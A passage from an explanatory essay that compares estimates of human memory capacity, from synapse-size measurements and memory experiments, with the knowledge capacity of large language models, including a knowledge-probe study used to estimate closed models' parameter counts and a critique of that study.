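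*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) compiled published spine sizes from several mammals, including measurements from the cortex of two people aged 40 and 85. Spine volumes and areas held 2 to 3 bits on average, and the average spine size allowed at most 5 to 11 distinguishable sizes. Karbowski and Urban had no pairs of spines to compare, so they had to assume how much a spine's size varies through random molecular change. They also found that spine sizes are almost as random as they can be for a given average. This could mean that the brain uses its storage fully, but sizes that varied by chance would give the same result.

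### One bit in the mouse cortex

A larger study of paired synapses found far less precision. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 neurons of one type in a mouse's visual cortex. In 160 cases, one neuron made exactly two synapses on another.

The sizes clustered around two values, roughly 0.04 and 0.17 cubic micrometers, with a wide spread around each. Both synapses of a pair were small in 49% of cases, both were large in 33%, and one was small and the other large in 18%. Within a cluster, the exact size of one synapse did not predict the exact size of the other. Shared history seemed to determine only whether a synapse was small or large, which is at most 1 bit. The mismatched pairs lower that figure, because they are about as common as they would be if each synapse independently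 had a 10% chance of ending up in the wrong cluster. A synapse with that error rate records only about half a bit.

The two studies compared synapses at different distances, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The rat synapses were within a few micrometers of each other on one dendrite, while half the mouse pairs were more than 46 micrometers apart, often on different branches. Activity near each synapse might have adjusted its exact size. If so, the fine differences store information that can't be detected by comparing distant synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues mention this possibility but suspect that much of the fine variation comes from random fluctuations, which continue even when drugs block the neurons' activity. Their two clusters disappeared when they included synapses from other types of neurons, so the 1-bit result applies to one kind of connection.

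| Source | Tissue | Distinguishable sizes | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | Rat hippocampus, CA1 | 26 | 4.7 |
| Samavat and colleagues | Rat hippocampus, CA1 | 24 | 4.1 to 4.6 |
| *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation (Learning)* | Dentate gyrus, before and after potentiation | 5, then 10 | 2, then 3 |
| Karbowski and Urban | Several mammals, including humans | 5 to 11 | 2 to 3 |
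| Dorkenwald and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex, one cell type | 2 | At most 1 |

The figure of 4.7 bits is therefore at the top of the range, and it comes from 17 pairs of synapses in one small region of the rat brain, so there is little reason to treat it as the average for synapses in the human brain. Human synapses may also differ from a rat's. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* reports that one type of synapse in the human temporal lobe has larger stores of signaling chemicals than researchers have found in other species.

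### The petabyte

The 4.7-bit figure became famous as a claim about the whole brain. In a Salk Institute press release, *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), the senior researcher Terrence Sejnowski said the measurements raised conservative estimates tenfold, to "at least a petabyte" (a thousand terabytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits). The scientific paper gives no figure for the whole brain. In Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold*, Bartol said a precise measurement of the whole brain's capacity was still "a long way off".

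An upper limit on the brain's storage depends on how many synapses it has, and published counts vary widely. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects many of them. A standard textbook gives about 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, for the whole brain, and another source gives 1.5 × 10¹⁴ for the neocortex alone. One study of cortical tissue found nearly 30,000 synapses per neuron. Most estimates give the cortex 10 to 20 billion neurons, so it would have 3 to 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses at that density. *Information storage in the brain*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ covers all of these.

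At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ synapses could hold at most 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 59 terabytes, and 10¹⁵ synapses could hold at most 590 terabytes. Storing a petabyte would take 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses, more than any of these counts. The maximum would be 25 to 250 terabytes at 2 bits per synapse, and 12.5 to 125 terabytes at 1 bit.

The factor of 10 seems to come from confusing sizes with bits. Bartol says in the release that there are ten times as many sizes as researchers had thought. According to Scientific American, researchers had previously distinguished only small, medium and large. Going from 3 sizes to 26 is nearly a ninefold increase, but it only triples the number of bits, from 1.6 to 4.7. The older estimates that AI Impacts quotes, of 10 to 100 terabytes, also assumed one byte (8 bits) per synapse. Using 4.7 bits instead would lower the 100 terabytes to 59.

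Nowinski's own calculation does reach petabytes, but it estimates the disk space a computer would need to list every synapse and the two neurons it connects, not how much the synapses could store. He multiplies 86 billion neurons by 10,000 synapses each, then halves the product because each synapse belongs to two neurons. At 14 bytes per synapse, the list would take about 6 petabytes.

### What a network can recall

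Synapses contribute to memory only if their network can use their strengths to recover what it learned. Since the 1960s, theorists have studied this with associative memories, simple networks that store patterns of activity and recall a whole pattern from a partial or damaged version.

In a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, each neuron is either on or off. To store a pattern, the network raises the weight between every two neurons in the same state and lowers it between those in different states. Each new pattern changes the same weights, so the patterns interfere, and recall fails beyond about 0.14 patterns per neuron. A network of 1,000 neurons can hold about 140 random patterns of 1,000 bits each. That is about 140,000 bits in a million connections, or 0.14 bits per connection, however precise the weights are.

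Storing a few patterns too many can suddenly make all of them impossible to recall (Knoblauch, Körner and colleagues, 2014, *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*).

Hopfield's rule is only one way to set the weights. In the late 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated that the best possible setting could store two random patterns for each connection coming into a neuron. Each neuron has to produce one correct bit per pattern, so the limit is 2 bits per weight, even if the weights have unlimited precision. Transformers trained on biographies also reach about 2 bits per parameter, but their design is so different that the match may be a coincidence.

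David Willshaw and colleagues had shown in 1969 that synapses with only two strengths can also store memories well. All the synapses start switched off, and storing a pattern switches on those between neurons that are active together. During recall, a neuron becomes active only if it gets input from every active neuron in the cue. If half the synapses are on and the cue has 10 active neurons, an unrelated neuron will get input from all 10 by chance once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times, so false recall is rare. If each pattern involves only a small share of the neurons, the network can store up to 0.69 bits per synapse out of a possible 1.

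These limits apply to extremely large networks. In *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014) calculated and simulated the capacity of smaller ones. Networks of realistic size reached only 20% to 40% of the theoretical limit when their synapses had two possible strengths and had to learn each pattern from a single presentation.

### Overwriting

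Willshaw's network can only switch synapses on. If it keeps learning, they will all eventually be on and it will recall nothing. An animal that learns throughout its life must also weaken synapses, and this gradually erases older memories.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated the usable capacity per synapse. Their model neuron receives a series of random patterns, each of which changes some of its synapses, and then has to distinguish those patterns from new ones. Recognizing a pattern with certainty counts as one bit, and recognizing it less reliably counts as a fraction of a bit. The usable capacity per synapse is the sum of these amounts for all past patterns, divided by the number of synapses.

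Changing every synapse with each new pattern leaves a strong trace of that pattern but wipes out the one before, while changing only a few leaves a fainter trace that lasts longer. With the best compromise, synapses that could take only two strengths stored at most about 0.11 bits each. Once a neuron had more than a certain number of synapses, its total storage grew only with the square root of their number, so four times as many synapses stored only twice as much.

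Giving synapses more strength levels helped less than the 4.7-bit figure might suggest. It made almost no difference in a neuron with few synapses, while in a neuron with many, capacity at first rose in proportion to the number of levels and then plateaued. Even synapses with continuous, unlimited strengths stored only 0.11 bits each on the same task. This figure is low partly because the neuron only has to answer yes or no. When it had to learn which of two responses to give to each pattern, it stored two to four times as much.

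At 0.11 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would hold 1.4 to 14 terabytes, about a fortieth of the ceiling at 4.7 bits. A single model neuron is a weak basis for estimating a brain's capacity, but the gap shows how much the ceiling can overstate what a brain could use.

More complicated synapses can slow forgetting. In 2005, Stefano Fusi and colleagues proposed the cascade model, in which a synapse has only two strengths but several hidden states, some harder to change than others. Recent experience can quickly alter synapses in easily changed states, while synapses in harder-to-change states preserve old memories. Barrett and van Rossum found that a cascade synapse with six states stored more bits than a simple synapse with two strengths, but no more than a simple synapse with six strengths.

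Marcus Benna and Fusi proposed a better design in 2016. They compared a synapse to a row of beakers connected by tubes, with the level of liquid in the first beaker representing the synapse's strength. Learning adds or removes liquid there. Liquid then flows slowly between the first beaker and larger ones further along, which later return the first towards its old level. In their model, the number of memories grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses instead of with its square root. The model requires each synapse to contain a chain of processes that run at very different speeds, and biologists haven't established that real synapses work this way.

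Repetition also recovers some of the loss. Dubreuil and colleagues found that networks that were shown each pattern many times, and changed slowly, could store several times as much as networks that were shown it once. They suggest that the hippocampus, which records single events, is more like the networks that learn from one showing, and that the neocortex is more like the slower ones.

### Storage beyond strength

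All these figures measure only what synaptic strengths could hold, and they assume fixed wiring. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* traces the idea that memory lies mainly in synaptic strengths to a hypothesis by the psychologist Donald Hebb. But brains also grow and remove synapses, and the pattern of connections between neurons can hold information too.

Suppose a neuron makes 1,000 synapses, each with a different one of its 10,000 neighbors. There are about 2⁴⁶⁸⁰ ways to choose the 1,000 neighbors, so the choice could hold about 4.7 bits per synapse. By coincidence, Bartol and colleagues found the same figure for synaptic strength, so counting both would double the ceiling. Knoblauch and colleagues use a higher limit, which treats each synapse's partner as a separate choice. With 10,000 possible partners, that would be 13.3 bits per synapse.

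They also modeled how a brain might use this capacity. In the model, synapses form at random places where an axon and a dendrite are close enough to connect. Synapses that help store a memory become permanent, and the others disappear and make room for new ones. In a small example, removing the synapses that stored nothing reduced a network from 49 synapses to 28 without changing what it could recall, so each remaining synapse held 1.75 times as much. They conclude that the pattern of connections might store so much more than the strengths of the synapses that the strengths hardly matter.

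That conclusion depends on how freely an adult brain can rewire itself. The process in the model is also slow, because a memory has to be repeated many times while suitable synapses form. Spacing out the repetitions worked better than doing them all at once, as it does when people study.

Where a synapse sits on a neuron could also affect storage capacity. Which inputs share a branch matters if each branch responds separately, and strongly only when several of its own inputs are active, but not if the neuron simply adds up all its inputs. Four inputs, for example, can be paired on two branches in three ways: AB and CD, AC and BD, or AD and BC. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2001 study in which Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel calculated that such branches, together with rewiring, could raise the capacity of a model neuron about tenfold. *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal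 CA1 pyramidal neurons* uses a formula to count the possible groupings in human and mouse neurons. Because the formula counts possible arrangements, it too gives only an upper limit on capacity.

Molecules inside cells might also store information. Samavat and colleagues say that biochemical changes could add to what spine sizes hold, and Bartol told Scientific American that his team hoped to map the chemicals that pass between neurons, which might have an even greater capacity. These possibilities are a reason to doubt that 4.7 bits is the most a synapse could hold, but nobody has put a comparable number on either, so they don't support any particular higher figure.

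### Duplicates, noise and turnover

Multiplying the number of synapses by the bits in each assumes that every synapse stores something different. The pairs that Bartol and colleagues measured show that this isn't always true, because if two synapses always have the same strength, the second adds no information. According to the Salk release, such doubling happens about 10% of the time in the hippocampus. Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff (2015), in *The Formation of Multi-synaptic Connections*, report that connected neurons in several layers of the cortex typically share 3 to 8 synapses. If five synapses carried the same value, together they would store only as many bits as one. In the mouse cortex, by contrast, Dorkenwald and colleagues saw only one synapse in 89% of connections, though some connections may have had others outside the tissue they imaged.

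Synapses are also noisy, because an arriving signal often releases none of the chemical that would carry it across. If the chance of release is p, averaging out the failures until the variation falls to 0.083 takes (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²) signals. For a p of 0.1, that is about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes at one per second. For a p of 0.5, it is about 145 signals, or two and a half minutes. Bartol and colleagues give these figures as the shortest time over which a synapse must average its inputs to set its size this precisely. Reading a synapse's strength that precisely from its signals would take about as many, yet people recognize a face in under a second. In that time, a neuron can add up signals from thousands of synapses, but it can't read 4.7 bits from each.

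Synapses also change size over time. According to Karbowski and Urban, small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. Some theorists therefore think that a lasting memory is spread over many synapses, so that losing any one of them does little harm. Storing a memory this way takes more synapses than it would if they were stable.

Many synapses also do work other than remembering facts. Paul Reber, a memory researcher at Northwestern University, told Scientific American that the brain's information includes how to speak, move, and feel and express emotions. He also doubts that capacity limits memory, arguing that the brain stores things more slowly than it experiences them. He compares it to an iPod with infinite storage, whose owner still has to buy and upload every song. Filling even the lowest ceiling, 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse, would take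 about 190,000 bits per second, day and night, for 80 years.

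## How much do people actually remember?

In *How Much do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much people must have stored to score as well as they do on memory tests. His answer was about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Synapse counts can only be used to estimate the most a brain could hold, which at 4.7 bits per synapse would be more than 100,000 times larger.

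### Two bits per second

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains Landauer's method. Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future, and compared what went in with what came out. He used his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short pieces of music, then took a test minutes to days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could raise the score.

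People can guess some answers without having seen the material, so the experimenters often gave the same test to a second group who hadn't seen it, and Landauer used the difference between the two groups' scores. Suppose a word is missing from a passage, and people who have never read the passage give the right word a probability of a quarter, while people who have read it give it a half. Reading has doubled the probability, which is a gain of one bit. If the readers spent half a second on each word and gained one bit from each, they learned 2 bits per second.

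Landauer's results were very close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. Someone awake 16 hours a day has about 1.7 billion waking seconds in 80 years. At 2 bits per second, that makes 3.4 billion bits, or 420 megabytes. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over 10⁹ bits and considers it accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

This sum assumes that people keep everything they still knew when tested. They had already had minutes or days to forget, so the rate leaves out some of the early losses, which are the fastest. In the 1880s, Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables and tested himself on them later. He lost about half of a list within an hour. He had about a fifth left after two days, and about the same after 20 days, according to Woodman and Polyn (2026), in *Visual memory*. Studying a list again slowed the forgetting. Woodman and Polyn also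 describe a study in which people recognized almost all of their high-school classmates' yearbook photographs 50 years after graduating.

Landauer also allowed for the slower losses, using measured rates of loss from long-term memory as well as rates of learning. The total depends on how fast these losses are. If half of what survives the first few days disappears every 20 years, an 80-year-old has about 1.1 billion of the 3.4 billion bits left. If half disappears every five years, the total never gets much above 300 million bits.

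People have estimated the capacity of human memory since at least 1666, when the scientist Robert Hooke multiplied the speed of his own thinking by his lifespan. In modern terms, his estimate was 2 × 10⁹ bits for himself and a twentieth of that for an average person, as Westbury (2015) recounts. The mathematician John von Neumann later got 10²⁰ bits by counting all the nerve impulses in a lifetime, but that measures brain activity rather than how much the brain retains.

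Hunter (1988) criticized Landauer's estimate in *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*. Landauer stated his main point in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. A person who has learned a billion bits may have had room for far more.

Later writers have often credited Landauer with much larger numbers. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) cites him for a lifetime capacity of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits. To store even 10¹³ bits in 80 years, a person would have to learn about 6,000 bits every waking second, 3,000 times the rate he measured. The error probably comes from anatomical estimates that people quote alongside his. Merkle mentions one such estimate, which assumes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses with a few bits each, as the kind of guesswork about the brain's hardware that Landauer avoided.

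### Ten thousand pictures

People are very good at recognizing pictures, so researchers have used them to look for a limit to memory. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures*, Standing (1973) showed five volunteers 10,000 photographs for five seconds each, at 2,000 a day for five days. Immediately after the last session, the volunteers looked at 160 pairs of photographs, each made up of one from the set and a new one, and tried to pick the one they had seen. They averaged 27.2 errors, an accuracy of 83%.

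Reviews disagree about this result. Woodman and Polyn write that the volunteers were still more than 90% correct after a week. But nobody had to remember any of the 10,000 pictures for more than four days, and the original data give 83%. The higher figure seems to belong to an earlier experiment with 2,560 photographs, for which *Conceptual and Visual Features Contribute to Visual Memory for Natural Images* (Huebner and Gegenfurtner, 2012) reports a score above 90%.

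Someone who has forgotten a picture still has an even chance of picking it, so 27 wrong answers imply about 54 forgotten pictures out of 160. Standing therefore estimated that the volunteers had retained about 6,600 of the 10,000. People retained 770 of 1,000 ordinary photographs, 615 of 1,000 words, and 880 of 1,000 striking photographs, such as a dog with a pipe in its mouth. The share retained fell as the sets grew, but the number kept rising with no sign of leveling off. Standing calculated that someone who saw a million striking pictures would retain about 731,400.

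To turn such scores into bits, Landauer imagined that the brain gives every picture a random code of a fixed length, and confuses two pictures if they get the same code. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* (Ferrara, Furlong and colleagues, 2017) applied this model to four- and six-year-olds who had seen 100 pictures of everyday objects. When the children had to choose between a picture they had seen and a new one of a different kind of object, they were right 96.5% of the time. Under the model, children guess when the two pictures share a code, and half of those guesses are right, so a 3.5% error rate means that 7% of the new pictures shared a code with an old one. If 100 codes make up about 7% of the possibilities, there are about 1,400 possible codes, and each takes 10.4 bits.

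*Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (Brady, Konkle and colleagues, 2008) used the same model for 14 adults who saw 2,500 objects. The table also includes Standing's experiment, with the bits calculated with the same formula.

| Experiment | Pictures studied | Correct choices | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues, children | 100 | 96.5% | 10.4 |
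| Brady and colleagues, adults | 2,500 | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Standing, adults | 10,000 | 83% | 14.6 |

The bits per picture go up while the scores go down because a longer list needs longer codes to distinguish its entries. The table is therefore not evidence that adults store more about each picture than children do. Brady and colleagues point out that the codes are like addresses, with no connection to what is in the picture. Remembering 80% of 100 colored letters would give the same code length as remembering 80% of 100 landscapes.

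Random codes also use more bits than necessary to tell old pictures from new ones. In the adults' experiment, participants must have mistaken about 16% of the new pictures for old ones. With the most efficient coding possible, a memory with that error rate needs only log₂(1/0.16) ≈ 2.6 bits per picture. Brains may well be less efficient, but nobody knows what coding they use, so the 13.8-bit estimate depends as much on Landauer's model as on memory itself.

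Another weakness of Standing's test was that a volunteer who remembered only "a wedding" could rule out a photograph of a beach. Brady and colleagues therefore made some of their alternatives much harder to reject. Volunteers still chose correctly 87.6% of the time when the alternative was another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it was the same object in a different state or pose. Brady and colleagues added 2 bits for each kind of detail, which brought the total to 17.8 bits. They describe this as a tenfold increase in capacity because the number of possible codes rises from about 14,000 to 228,000, but the number of bits rises by only 29%.

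Over the five-and-a-half-hour session, 17.8 bits for each of 2,500 objects comes to 2.2 bits per second, close to Landauer's rate. Each picture was on the screen for only three seconds, and counting only that time gives 5.9 bits per second.

Scores also depend on how easy the pictures are to tell apart. Huebner and Gegenfurtner showed people 219 photographs for three quarters of a second each. The volunteers scored 90% against unrelated alternatives, but 79% when the alternative resembled the original in subject and appearance. *False memories when viewing overlapping scenes* describes an experiment with 400 pictures of doors, in which people scored about 85%. Accuracy dropped by 20% when the researchers removed the details around the doors. Standing's pictures may have been unusually easy to tell apart. Oliva (2008) quotes him recalling that they came from distinct categories, with only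 a few pictures in each.

Prior knowledge also helps people remember. The Psychonomic Society's *Visual long-term memory is massive, but only if the memories are meaningful* reports that volunteers remembered objects much better from intact images than from lightly scrambled ones. Someone who already knows what dogs and pipes look like can remember a dog with a pipe by storing little more than the combination.

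### The size of a language

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated the size of one large body of knowledge, what an adult knows of English. For each part of the language, they worked out how uncertain a learner is at the start and how uncertain an adult still is, and took the difference as what the adult has learned.

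| Kind of knowledge | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Which sounds make up each word | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| What words mean | 12,000,000 | 554,000 to 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8 million to 40.8 million |

Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that an adult knows about 40,000 words and idioms. Specifying a word's sounds takes 43 bits on average if earlier sounds don't help predict later ones, but only 16 bits if the previous three sounds are used to predict the next. Using more than three would lower the figure further, so they settled on 10 bits per word, compared with Landauer's 30 to 50.

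In an experiment on word frequency, 251 people judged which of two words was more common, and they were right 76.6% of the time. People would do about that well if they remembered only which of four frequency levels each word belonged to, which takes 2 bits per word.

Meaning makes up 96% of the total and is by far the hardest part to measure, because there is no accepted theory of what meaning is. Mollica and Piantadosi imagined a 300-dimensional space where words with similar meanings are close together. A child who has never heard the word "accordion" has no idea where it belongs in this space, while an adult can place it in a small region but may not be sure whether a concertina counts. Mollica and Piantadosi used the distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of how words are related, to estimate that learning a word's place this precisely takes about 1 bit per dimension, or 300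 bits per word.

Their lower bound assumes instead that children are born with 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which. The number of ways to match them is 40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 and so on down to 1, and picking out the right one takes about 554,000 bits. The true figure for meaning could therefore be anywhere from a twentieth of their best guess to several times that guess.

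Learning 12.5 million bits over 18 years works out to about 1,900 bits a day, which would take 16 minutes at Landauer's rate. A whole language is also only about 1% of his billion-bit estimate. That small share is less surprising because Mollica and Piantadosi counted what people know about English, not what they know about the world. Their 300 bits for "accordion" cover which objects the word applies to, but not how to play one or memories of hearing one played.

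### Ten bits per second

According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people express about 10 bits of information per second, averaged over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorizing digits and solving a Rubik's cube. A typist who copies 120 words a minute presses about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, so the typing conveys about 10 bits per second.

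The senses take in far more than people remember. One eye has about 6 million cones, the cells that detect color. Each produces about 270 bits per second, so together they produce about 1.6 billion bits per second.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei has argued that the 10-bit figure would be much higher if it included the unconscious signals that let a person stand, walk or reach for something. The typist's fingers also have to land in the right place with the right force, which counting letters doesn't measure. Zheng and Meister expected resistance to the idea that brains are so slow, but they maintain that the flow of information through the senses is very different from the flow through behavior.

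The figure seems reasonable for deliberate actions, and it limits how much memory anyone could demonstrate. If a person spent every waking second of 80 years answering questions at 10 bits per second, the answers would contain 17 billion bits. But the figure doesn't limit how much the person has stored. Brady's volunteers didn't know which of the 2,500 objects would come up in the test, so they had to remember far more objects than they were tested on. In the same way, people have to remember many things they will never be asked about.

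### Why these estimates fall so far below the ceiling

With 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each, the brain's maximum storage is about 140,000 times Landauer's 3.4 billion bits. The first figure measures how much the brain could hold and Landauer's measures how much people have been shown to remember, so a large gap is no reason to think either number is wrong.

The ideal observer that Knoblauch and colleagues imagine can read synapses directly, but a brain can't, so its usable capacity is below the ceiling. This explains part of the gap. If real synapses stored only 0.11 bits each, like those of the model neurons in the previous section, the ratio would fall from 140,000 to about 3,300.

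Some of the rest must be knowledge that the tests don't measure. Merkle gives the example of learning to ride a bicycle, which Landauer didn't include. Perception is probably a bigger omission. Landauer's volunteers could already see, hear and read, and his 2 bits per second measures only what they learned during an experiment. Nobody has measured how many bits a baby stores in learning to see.

A test can also miss a memory because it doesn't offer the right cue. In Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold says that people who can't recall many words from a list of 100 can still pick out the listed words from among 100 new ones with about 90% accuracy. Recognition tests don't reveal every memory either. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* reports that objects people found hard to recall still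 influenced their judgments about three weeks later.

Some of what people remember may not be tied to any particular event. *Graceful forgetting* (de Cheveigné, 2025) proposes that the brain repeatedly summarizes its memories to make room for new ones, keeping something more like statistics than recordings. Someone who has eaten thousands of breakfasts may know very well what breakfast is like but remember few of them individually, so a test about one particular morning would reveal almost nothing.

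The total is hard to estimate. The senses deliver around a billion bits per second, so the brain could reach the ceiling in a lifetime by keeping only one bit in 5,000. A shortage of input can't explain the gap. But much of that input is repetitive, since what we see usually changes little from one moment to the next, and nobody has shown that the brain keeps anything close to one bit in 5,000. Dudai (1997), in *How Big Is Human-Memory, or On Being Just Useful Enough*, wrote that science had given "only a very partial answer" to the question of how much we remember, and that is still true of skills and perception.

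The brain may also use many more synapses than its memories need. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have much more storage capacity than content. Similarly, a library that shelves a copy of each book under every subject it covers needs far more space than one that keeps single copies, but its readers have many more ways to find each book.

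## Do models hold more knowledge than people, and more per connection?

A model with a trillion parameters that stored 2 to 3.6 bits in each would hold 250 to 450 gigabytes. The lower figure is 2,000 times the 125 megabytes that Landauer estimated people remember. But 10¹⁴ synapses could hold up to 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits each, over 200 times the model's lower figure. Whether the model or the person comes out ahead therefore depends on which human figure is used. Neither comparison is fair, because the model's figure is a usable capacity, Landauer's is stored content, and the 59 terabytes is a storage ceiling. The table compares only quantities of the same kind.

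| Quantity | Model with 10¹² parameters | Person with 10¹⁴ synapses | Who has more in total | Who has more per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage ceiling | 2 terabytes, at 16 bits per parameter | 12.5 to 59 terabytes, at 1 to 4.7 bits per synapse | Person, 6 to 29 times | Model, 3 to 16 times |
| Usable capacity | 250 to 450 gigabytes, at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.4 terabytes, at 0.11 bits per synapse | Person, 3 to 6 times | Model, 18 to 33 times |
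| Stored content | Unknown, but at most 250 to 450 gigabytes | 125 megabytes (Landauer's billion bits) | Probably the model, at most 2,000 to 3,600 times | Probably the model, at most 200,000 to 360,000 times |

A person has a hundred times as many connections as the model, so dividing by connections always shifts the result a hundredfold in the model's favor. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, its lead in the first two rows grows tenfold.

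The middle row is the least reliable because its figure for models comes from small networks trained on each item hundreds or thousands of times, while the 0.11 bits comes from a calculation for one model neuron shown each pattern once. In Elizabeth Gardner's calculation, the best possible weights hold 2 bits each. If synapses could reach 2 bits with enough repetition, the brain's usable capacity would be 25 terabytes and the model's lead per connection would nearly vanish.

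Hinton's claim is about the last row, where the model's entry is only an upper limit.

### How full is a model?

If a person holds a billion bits of knowledge and a chatbot holds a thousand times as much, the chatbot holds 10¹² bits, which would fill half the capacity of a trillion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter. If it holds two hundred times as much as a person, which would fit Hinton's "hundreds of times", that would fill a tenth. Either is possible, but nobody has measured how many bits of knowledge a working chatbot holds.

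The closest thing to an inventory is Allen-Zhu and Li's guess that English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. A model that learned all of it would know at most 14 times as much as Landauer's average person and would use less than 1% of its capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much more demanding estimate for Wikidata, a public database with far more entries than Wikipedia has articles. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorizing all its facts would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

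A model's weights have to hold grammar, vocabulary and whatever lets it solve problems as well as facts, and nobody knows what share of the space goes to facts. Most facts appear too rarely in training for a model to store them well. So a trillion-parameter model could be full and still contain far fewer than 2 trillion bits of facts.

### Judging a model's size by what it knows

For three years, Bojie Li, chief scientist at the startup Pine AI, asked each new chatbot about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at his old university in China. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the contest but gave fake names for its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

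In April 2026, he published a much larger version of this test, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Its questions cover facts that a model can't work out and so must have stored, such as the year a contest began. The number of such facts a model has stored puts a lower limit on its parameter count, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish for their main models.

The test has 1,400 questions, 557 of them from Wikidata. Many of those ask when a university, museum or bridge opened. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote most of the rest. Bojie Li sorted the questions into seven levels using six models of increasing ability, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to level 3, for example, if the third model gets it right and the second doesn't. None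 of the six could answer the questions in level 7.

He then tested 93 open-weight models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. The same relationship can be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters. StepFun's Step-3.7 Flash scored 66.7%, which is 15.9 points lower, so its estimate is a tenth as large, at 470 billion.

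He tested these estimates by predicting the size of each open model from the other 92. Half the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size and 72% were within a factor of 2, but the prediction for one model with 70 billion parameters was 490 billion. The 90% range extends about 3.2-fold in each direction, which for GPT-5.5 means 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. Even that range may be too narrow, because there are very few open models above a trillion parameters to check the line against.

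The scoring rule adds more uncertainty. The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis for *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and got 1.5 trillion. The original rule took off a point for each wrong answer. Small models guessed wrong so often on hard questions that their scores at those levels should have been negative, but the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the study's description. This made small models look better and flattened the line relating score to model size, so each extra point at the top of the scale stood for a much larger increase in size. Sturb and LawrenceC also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had errors in the answer key. One asked when Oxford University was founded, which could be 1096, when teaching already took place there, or 1248,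 when it got a royal charter.

Bojie Li accepted the criticism and replied that he had produced the study with AI agents in about four days. He added that ten reasonable-looking scoring methods gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. For now, he wrote, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The 4.7 trillion estimate comes from his revised version, which no longer penalizes wrong answers and leaves out 89 faulty questions.

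So Hinton's figure of a trillion connections may be too low for a leading model of 2026, but the test can't show by how much. It also can't show that closed models store more knowledge per parameter than open ones, because it assumes that both store the same amount.

A sturdier result, from open models alone, is that among 100 released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to overturn the finding, but it held. If the older models had had a lot of room that better training could fill with rare facts, some of the newer ones should have filled it. Perhaps the newer models were short of room, or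 perhaps their training text still mentioned these facts too rarely, but the test can't distinguish the two.

### Guessing and refusing

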